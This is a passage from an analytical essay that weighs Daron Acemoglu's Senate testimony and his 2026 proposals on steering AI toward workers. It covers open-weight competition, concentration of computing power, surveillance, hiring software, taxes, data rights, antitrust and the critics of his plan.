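Acemoglu saw two ways the market could develop. Open-source models and many small providers might keep it competitive, which would prevent a monopoly over AI tools and data but would not resolve many of his other worries. Or a few companies with a lead in data and large general-purpose models could dominate. They would take most of the profits and gain influence over the direction of technology. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked about this risk, Acemoglu said nobody knew whether open source would be a strong enough check. He said computing power and data were already highly centralized.

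Open models have since become strong competitors. Most are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, but their developers seldom fully explain how they trained them. None of the 16 notable releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with its full data recipe. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score on a combined index that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

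Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models accounted for 80% of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and more than 95% of revenue (summarized in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that by August 2026, open-weight models were processing 56% of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Open models appear to be gaining, but these figures don't establish how quickly because they cover different sets of users. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise".

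Cowen asked Acemoglu why he worried that AI would centralize power when many large American companies were using open models, often from China. Cowen expected the gains to go to users, as they had with electricity. Acemoglu said he went back and forth on this. He put the chance that companies building large models would not capture most of the gains at about 30%, a figure he admitted he was making up. Cowen asked why it was not 95%. Acemoglu answered that the valuations of AI companies and the rivalry between the United States and China both pointed to a winner-take-all contest.

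That is weak evidence, because investors can overestimate how much of a market a company will keep, and governments compete over AI for military reasons even if no company can dominate it. Open models also limit what the leading laboratories can charge. Patience (2026) observes in *Edition 15* that open models can do this without winning market share. Cowen's argument about access to models is the stronger one.

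Acemoglu's answer to Ossoff about computing power has held up better. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anyone can download a large open model, but serving it to millions of people takes many of the same chips. Even in Acemoglu's 30% scenario, the profits might go to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which would shift the concentration to those companies.

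Competition also depends on a few developers continuing to give their models away. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, another service that offers access to many models, were open-weight. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Those developers could stop releasing new open models, and the US government considered banning open models that summer but decided against it.

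Open models do even less to change who controls data. A new company that downloads one does not get Google's records of what people search for and buy, or Meta's records of their friendships. The model also does not remove the incentive to sell users' attention. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted that users can remove an open model's safeguards, a risk of spreading AI widely that Acemoglu's case for decentralization leaves out.

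### Surveillance by governments and employers

Hassan also asked how Chinese surveillance tools were spreading. Acemoglu said that China lagged in most areas of AI but had caught up in facial recognition and censorship, where it had invested most. He said that China's middle class had multiplied but its aspirations had not shown up in politics, and he attributed much of this to the state's intensive use of data. He added that Huawei alone had exported surveillance technology to more than 60 countries, most of them not democracies.

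That number is higher than in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), where Steven Feldstein counted at least 50 countries with AI surveillance technology from Huawei and 63 with technology from any Chinese company. Feldstein also found American surveillance technology in 32 countries. This complicates Acemoglu's hope that US leadership would steer AI in a better direction.

Acemoglu's written claim about exports is based on *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. Their imports of American AI did not follow this pattern. The study provides good evidence about who buys surveillance AI, but its evidence about how the technology affects democracy is weaker. The purchases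 coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions, but a government that is already becoming more repressive would also want more surveillance.

Acemoglu told Peters that he saw no huge issues yet with the American government, apart from a few local law enforcement agencies using unreliable systems. He worried more about employers, writing that intensive monitoring harms workers and does little to raise productivity.

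Senator Josh Hawley asked what limits to set on AI in hiring and mentioned reports that Amazon's software had discriminated against women. Acemoglu described a system that detects that graduates do well in the labor market and starts to favor them for semi-manual jobs, rejecting good candidates who lack a degree. As more employers use it, people come to accept that an electrician should have been to college, although the original decision was wrong. He had the same concern about software that decides promotions or assigns shifts, and wanted managers trained to value their own judgment.

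Managers can make worse hiring decisions than software. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, and the more often managers overruled its recommendations, the worse their hires were. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel compared job interviews by an AI voice agent with interviews by human recruiters. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and more of them were still in the job after a month.

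Human recruiters made the final decisions in that experiment, which is close to the arrangement Acemoglu favors. Neither study tests his concern about norms, because a bad rule could spread across the labor market even if each employer's software seemed to work well.

### From inequality to weaker democracy

Acemoglu believes that unequal societies lose faith in democracy, which links these political dangers to his economic argument. His belief follows an idea he traces to Alexis de Tocqueville, that people take part as citizens when they believe they can succeed and are getting a fair share.

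His first piece of evidence is that polarization and support for extreme candidates grew most in the parts of the United States hit hardest by Chinese imports. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and colleagues found that in these places, mostly white counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while counties where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both.

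Similar economic shocks can therefore have opposite political effects. Drawing on the economist Dani Rodrik, Ozturk explains in *The Economist versus Acemoglu* that economic losses create resentment, but politicians influence whether people blame banks and corporations or migrants and minorities. Ozturk, who largely sides with Acemoglu, also cautions that the research does not prove that globalization alone caused Trump's rise.

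For robots, Acemoglu cites *Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen. They found that Trump did better in 2016 in areas more exposed to robots, and estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. The margins in those states were so small that many other things could have changed the result. The study also looks at votes for one candidate, which are a poor measure of whether people have turned against democracy.

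The last step in Acemoglu's argument, that inequality undermines support for democracy, comes from his paper with Nicolás Ajzenman, Cevat Aksoy and others, *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*. Using surveys from more than 100 countries, they found that people who had lived longer under democracy supported it more, but almost entirely where it had performed well. In the main results, good performance means economic growth, control of corruption, peace, political stability and public services. These results are more direct evidence that support for democracy depends on performance than that inequality undermines it. They also suggest that AI could strengthen support for democracy through faster growth and better public services, which might offset some of the damage from a wider pay gap.

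## Whether government can change the direction of AI

Acemoglu assumes in his proposals that a government can influence which technologies companies develop, as well as how people use them. He gave the senators examples from industrial Britain, American research funding and renewable energy.

### Earlier changes of direction

In Acemoglu's account, the first hundred years of the Industrial Revolution were "simply awful" for working people. Incomes stagnated, hours grew longer, and pollution and epidemics damaged health. Early industrialists used machines largely to automate work and control workers, and almost no institutions protected them. Handloom weavers' real wages fell by at least 25%, according to a later paper by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson cited in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026).

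Acemoglu says that after 1850, new technology began to raise workers' productivity and give them a larger part in production. He links this to politics. Britain extended the vote in stages between 1867 and 1928, legalized trade unions and abolished "master and servant" laws that had made it hard to quit a job. It also invested in public health and schools.

Historians disagree about how bad the early period was and why it ended. Charles Feinstein estimated that living standards barely improved before the 1850s, while Gregory Clark found larger gains. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen dates the stagnation to between 1800 and 1840 and attributes the recovery mainly to capital accumulation. If Allen is right, wages began to rise decades before most working men could vote, so democracy could not have started the recovery, though it may have helped to sustain it.

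Acemoglu's American example was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had used investment and competitions to advance self-driving cars and dexterous robots. Public funding clearly moved those fields, although both are automation technologies. In their 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues add the example of electronic health records. About 10% of US hospitals used them before a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties, and nearly all did within a decade. But a government can spread a technology quickly without making it good for the people who use it. Christine Sinsky and colleagues found in 2016 that doctors spent almost two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients.

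Senator Jacky Rosen asked how international standards for AI could reflect democratic values. In Adkins's transcript, Acemoglu concedes that the United States cannot control what China does, but compares AI with climate change, where skeptics had said Western efforts were pointless if China and India would not join in. Investment led by Western countries then made renewable energy attractive in those countries too.

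This is the best of his examples, though China's own investment did much to make solar panels cheap. Research on cars also supports the general idea. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that higher fuel prices led carmakers to develop more clean technology and less dirty technology. But unlike a car's emissions, an AI tool's benefit to workers can't be measured in advance.

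The most direct evidence about AI comes from China, whose government Acemoglu does not want to imitate. He cites a study by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman of facial-recognition companies there. Those that won police contracts with access to plenty of surveillance data went on to develop more commercial software. So a state can change the direction of AI, at least when it is a large customer and knows exactly what it wants.

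### Public research and computing power

Acemoglu's first proposal was that the federal government fund research on AI that complements workers. He admitted that this is hard to target in the abstract and suggested starting with education, health care and skilled trades. A new agency, perhaps called the National Institutes of Computing, would coordinate the work as the National Institutes of Health does for medicine. When Peters asked each witness for the one thing government should do, Acemoglu chose this agency. Hu chose an amendment to the Civil Rights Act, and Vallor wanted to change companies' incentives.

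The main difficulty is the small scale of federal AI research. Acemoglu and colleagues put federal spending on it at close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, while the NIH spends more than $45 billion. Industry hired almost 70% of American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The three economists think $3 billion is enough to make a difference. That is plausible for neglected questions, such as why some people make worse decisions with AI than either they or the AI would make alone, but much less plausible for the large models that most tools run on.

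The federal government has not taken up the idea. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting more than half the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science. Congress rejected most of the cut. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration promised that AI would complement people's work rather than replace it, but the plan's measures for workers were mostly about training and labor-market research. By February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues were asking for something smaller, an AI division that would advise other agencies.

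An expert agency is also hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's call for democratic control of AI. In his October 2026 exchange with Gans, he warned against relying too much on technocracy. The NIH lets scientists make most of its grant decisions. Congress would have to set the new agency's goals itself for voters to have much say.

At the hearing, Acemoglu told Ossoff that if computing power became scarcer, government might need to concern itself with where it goes, especially for national security. This idea is not in his written list. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips. In 2024, the National Science Foundation started a pilot program to give researchers access to computing power, but that is much more modest than deciding how companies use theirs.

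### Taxes on labor and machines

Acemoglu also wants to tax labor and equipment equally. He testified that firms and workers together pay 25–30% in taxes on labor, while firms and investors pay only about 5% on equipment and computers.

This example treats the tax rates as simple mark-ups on price. A firm can do a job with labor that costs 100 before tax or with a machine that costs 115. With equal rates, the firm would choose labor. At the 25% rate, the labor costs 125 and the machine about 121, so the firm buys the machine even though it is less efficient. It would buy any machine that costs less than about 119 before tax, or less than about 124 if the rate on labor were 30%.

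The rates come from *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They put the tax on labor at 25.5% to 33.5%, so the testimony is slightly cautious. They put the tax on equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s, falling to about 5% after a 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. They calculated these rates from taxes on wages and on income from capital, so the mark-up example shows the direction of the bias better than its size. They estimated that ideal tax rates would raise employment by about 4% and labor's share of national income by less than one percentage point.

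The 5% figure was already becoming outdated when Acemoglu testified, because the full deduction had begun to shrink in 2023. In July 2025, Congress permanently restored it and also let firms immediately deduct domestic research costs, including software development. The same law gave workers temporary income-tax deductions for tips and overtime but did not change payroll taxes. On this proposal, policy has moved away from what Acemoglu wanted.

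Taxing labor and capital equally would help people compete with machines, but it would not favor pro-worker AI over other AI. Higher taxes on investment would make software that assists an electrician more expensive, along with software that replaces one. Cutting payroll taxes, another of Acemoglu's options, would avoid that increase, but those taxes pay for Social Security and much of Medicare, so Congress would have to replace the revenue.

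### Data and advertising

In a data market, people would have legal rights over the data they create, and companies would pay for it. Acemoglu argued that free data discourages investment in better data. Payment would give people a reason to produce reliable information, and might make businesses built entirely on holding users' attention less attractive.

Acemoglu told Ossoff that individual ownership of data would not work. Tracking every use would be too much of a burden for individuals, and most people's data is easy to replace. If one person wants to be paid for helping a model identify cats, a company can turn to somebody else, and the price collapses. He suggested that groups such as writers or artists might own data collectively instead.

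Ossoff asked how this compared with a fiduciary model, under which companies would owe duties of care to the people whose data they hold. Acemoglu said nobody knew which would work best. He thought the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, had the right philosophy but had backfired, perhaps helping large companies because they could better afford to comply. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found some support for this. Soon after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors and mostly dropped small ones, so the vendor market became more concentrated.

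Progress toward paying for data has come through the courts. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The settlement resembles the collective payment Acemoglu has in mind, but it resolved claims over pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, which requires no payment.

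A tax on digital ads that use personal data would make them less profitable. This would discourage the most manipulative practices and leave more room for services funded by subscriptions, like Netflix, or donations, like Wikipedia. Acemoglu told Hassan that investors will fund companies that collect data for a decade before they make money, which keeps out competitors with other business models. In 2024, he and Simon Johnson proposed a 50% tax on a company's annual digital ad revenue above $500 million.

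Maryland has taxed digital advertising since 2022 at rates of up to 10%. The rates depend on a company's size, not on whether the ads use personal data, so the tax gives platforms little reason to change their methods. International politics has also made such taxes harder to adopt. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

### Surveillance and mergers

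Acemoglu wanted the government to use funding and leadership to move technology away from monitoring, and to set clearer legal limits on collecting personal data. He also suggested that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could restrict surveillance that harms workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues give an economic reason for such limits. Close monitoring reduces a firm's need to motivate its workers in other ways, such as sharing profits. In their example from Colombia, a call-center company uses AI to analyze video from employees' homes. The system logs workers as idle if they stop typing and sends managers screenshots of people eating at their desks.

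OSHA would be a slow route, since the Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the agency took more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues were still suggesting that health and safety rules might need an update to cover monitoring. States could act sooner, but in October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. Acemoglu's own advice was not entirely consistent, because he also told Hassan that government should invest more in tracking where extremism is taking place, which would require surveillance.

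His last proposal was to use antitrust law to make room for companies with different ideas. He told Ossoff that he cared as much about stopping mergers as about other remedies, because the largest technology companies had bought dozens of rivals in ten years and often sidelined their technology. The 2026 paper adds that startups design products with a sale to one of these companies in mind, so the buyers' priorities spread through the industry.

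More has happened on antitrust than on any of the other proposals, with mixed results. Federal judges ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized search, and in 2025 that it had done the same in parts of online advertising. The judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some data with competitors and barred exclusive deals for its Gemini AI app. The case closest to Acemoglu's complaint challenged Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The government lost it in November 2025, which shows how hard it is to undo a merger years later.

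### The nine policy directions of 2026

Acemoglu's February 2026 paper with Autor and Simon Johnson sets out nine policy directions, four of which replace the single proposal on research in his testimony.

| Testimony, 2023 | Paper, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research funding and a new agency | Grants, competitive prizes, an advisory AI division, and public spending on health and education |
| Equal taxes on labor and equipment | Kept |
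| Data markets | Narrowed to workers' and creators' rights over their expertise |
| Digital ad taxes | Dropped |
| Limits on surveillance | Reduced to one example under worker voice |
| Antitrust | Kept |
| None | A voice for workers in how firms develop and use AI |
| None | Looser occupational licensing |

According to an opinion article in Dhaka Courier, the three economists had already called for two of the additions, worker voice and public AI expertise, in a separate program in 2023. The paper is about work and so leaves out the pro-citizen half of Acemoglu's argument, which is probably why it drops the ad tax.

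The most practical addition is to use public spending to influence the direction of AI. Government insurance programs pay 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spend on health care, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Medicare could, for example, pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. This would require no new agency, and it would make government a large customer for these tools, as Chinese police forces are for facial recognition.

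Looser licensing is harder to reconcile with the other proposals. The three economists want to let nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do, and junior craft workers more of what senior ones do. That would help these workers and probably their customers. But licenses help protect electricians from the fall in relative pay that taxi drivers suffered, so removing them could make an otherwise helpful tool worse for experienced workers.

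### Whether there is a market failure

Economists usually want a government to intervene when a market has failed in some identifiable way. Fossil fuels are the standard example, because their price left out the cost of pollution. Gans argued that the 2026 paper never establishes a comparable failure for AI. He conceded that it spends "a little time" on the question, but he could not see how its answer led to its policies, which he called a laundry list of things the three economists would like anyway.

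The paper does identify one clear failure, which arises when workers earn more than they could elsewhere, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on wage premiums. Suppose a worker earns 135 but could earn and produce only 100 in another job, and a machine can do the same work for 120. The firm saves 15 by automating, but the worker loses 35. Together they are 20 worse off because the firm has spent 120 to free labor worth only 100 elsewhere. Managers may also automate to weaken a union, even when automation does little for productivity.

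Acemoglu and colleagues give two other explanations, the industry's business models and its fixation on AGI, but these are weaker. If pro-worker tools were more profitable, somebody could get rich by selling them. The three economists accept that the market might correct itself in the long run. They also admit they have only anecdotes, not authoritative estimates, about how much AI investment goes into automation.

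Gans is therefore right about part of the list. Antitrust and equal taxes address problems the paper describes. Rights over expertise do too, because a company that trains AI on its employees' work without paying them extra is using something valuable for free. Licensing and government expertise are much more loosely linked to the paper's problems. Even the clear failure depends on facts about each job that a tax on all equipment would not reflect.

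### Planners, companies and unions

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, took Gans's criticism further. It argues that nobody can plan a technology's effects on jobs, because those effects depend on millions of decisions by businesses. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and GPS made ride-hailing and delivery apps possible. AEI argues that officials lack the local knowledge to foresee such changes, so it would limit government to supporting education and training, keeping markets competitive and providing safety nets.

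Not all of these examples favor leaving technology alone. The number of bank tellers has fallen sharply since about 2010, as customers moved to online banking. The US military developed GPS, so the government helped create the ride-hailing industry, though without planning to. The government also cannot avoid influencing AI while it taxes labor more heavily than software and pays for so much of health care and education.

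AEI's point about prediction is much stronger, and an example in the 2026 paper supports it. An AI assistant called Empowerment Companion guides cleaners, many of them with disabilities, through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools differ little technically, and they cannot say whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. If their guess is right, a government that funds a helpful tool cannot be sure it will stay helpful.

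The three economists propose competitions to address the knowledge problem. Many teams would try different approaches, so the government would not have to pick one in advance. China runs its industrial policy somewhat like this and lets most of the subsidized companies fail. The economists doubt that American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said at the paper's launch that government alone could not change AI's direction and that researchers' priorities had to change, while Autor spoke of steering AI "modestly".

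Critics on the left think the plan does too little about power. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, defended Acemoglu against The Economist in August 2026 but still called his proposals "all too vague". A month later, Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026) praised his attention to institutions but called for a fuller account of class and worker organization.

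The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, since the tax proposals are quite specific. The complaint about organization is harder to answer, because Acemoglu's own account of Britain's recovery gives unions an important part, yet none of his six proposals to the Senate mentions them. The 2026 paper gives worker voice one paragraph and does not explain how workers would get it.

Unions can also deal with the problem AEI raises, because they bargain over how employers use a tool after it exists. Six weeks before the hearing, Hollywood writers ended a strike with a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. The writers did not need to predict what AI would be able to do. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so few could win similar terms.
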